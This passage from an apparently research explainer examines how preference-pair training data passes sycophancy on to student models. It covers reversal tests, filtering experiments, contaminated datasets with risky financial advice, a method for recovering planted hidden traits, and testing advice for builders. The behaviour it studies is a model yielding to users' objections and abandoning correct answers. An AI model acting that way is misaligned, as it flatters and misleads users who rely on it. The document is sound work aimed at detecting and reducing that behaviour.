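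This fits the idea of a diffuse signal. If one pair of models wrote all the responses, every example may lean the same way, so a selected subset has little advantage over a random one. In a dataset from many sources, examples lean in different directions, so selection matters. However, the scores used only the first 20 tokens of each response and would miss anything later.

Blank and colleagues also trained students on random samples of the size-ranked pairs. The rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. Shrinking the dataset at random is therefore an inefficient way to remove the behaviour. These results are not evidence that the signal is spread across many pairs, since if a few pairs were highly influential, a random sample would also contain a proportional share of them.

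### Rival explanations

The most obvious alternative is that the model learned from the data to favor agreement in general. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) develop this account in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If the preferred responses tend to support the user's views, a reward model learns to value agreement, even if no single example looks sycophantic, and further training amplifies the tendency to agree.

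Blank and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 5 score how strongly each response endorsed the user's stance. The judge did not know which response was the chosen one. Chosen and rejected responses agreed with users about equally often, 5.9% and 6.4% of the time. When exactly one of the two agreed, the outcome depended on whether the user was right:

| User's stance | Pairs in which one response agrees | Agreeing response is the chosen one |
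|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3% |
| Unverifiable | 822 | 49.6% |
| False | 3,761 | 10.6% |

These pairs appear to teach the student to correct users who are wrong, which is strong evidence that they do not simply teach agreement. They are weaker evidence about deference to complaints, because a scan for agreement with an opinion does not measure how a model reacts when told that its own answer is wrong. Several of the test's objections also contain an order, such as "Correct yourself." A student that had learned to follow instructions more eagerly might obey, and neither the scan nor the filters test for this.

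Another explanation is that training brings out a character the model already has. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviours produced by a small version of Olmo 3's SFT, such as bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples that a probe, a judge or another method flagged as responsible rarely worked better than removing random ones. Training only on coding problems still produced most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had acquired an assistant character before SFT, and that almost any assistant-like data brings out all of that character's behaviours.

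The Olmo 3 SFT model almost always gave in to objections that named an answer, which suggests that it already had a tendency to yield that could be elicited. But that tendency alone cannot explain the reversal test, in which swapping the labels on the same text almost eliminated the behaviour.

Rosser and Lee found that filtering clearly reduced only one behaviour, refusal. But their methods did work on a deliberately contaminated dataset, half of which was risky financial advice. When they removed the half that a judge scored worst, misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to zero. Together with the results on harmful compliance in OLMo 2, this suggests that filtering works only when the responses themselves show the unwanted behaviour.

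### What a builder can do

The first precaution is to test candidate generators before they write any data. The two-turn test needs only short answers and an automatic check, so it takes far less computation than generating 100,000 pairs. If the chosen model gives in 20 times as often as the rejected model, that is a warning, even if both rates look low. The same comparison makes sense for other traits that matter, such as compliance with harmful requests. Closely matched rates don't guarantee that the pairs won't pass on sycophancy, as Qwen3 14B and 4B show, and choosing two similar models may also shrink the quality gap that makes the pairs useful. Blank and colleagues did not measure that trade-off.

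Mixing generators and letting a judge decide each pair is the better-tested option. It reduced the increase in sycophancy in Olmo 3, and Tülu 3's official data produced no increase. The risk remains because a judge will often prefer responses from capable models, which are often more sycophantic. With many generators, a builder can also look for individual models whose responses cause problems and drop them, which worked well for reducing harmful compliance.

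A newer tool may help identify hidden traits before full training. Hu, Koyejo and Potts keep the model frozen and search for an instruction that lowers the DPO loss on a dataset, then have the model express it in words. For nearly all their student models, at least one of three attempts produced a text from which an auditor could often guess the planted trait, while random data almost always produced generic instructions. They tested the method only on data selected to carry a trait, and the recovered texts include invented details, such as a digression about carbohydrates in a text about flattery.

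The builder still has to test the trained model after each stage, because Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning did not remove the problem. The test should include several kinds of objection, with and without a proposed answer. It should also include questions that the model first got wrong, because a model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on the 1,000 questions used here but be useless to a user who had spotted a real mistake.
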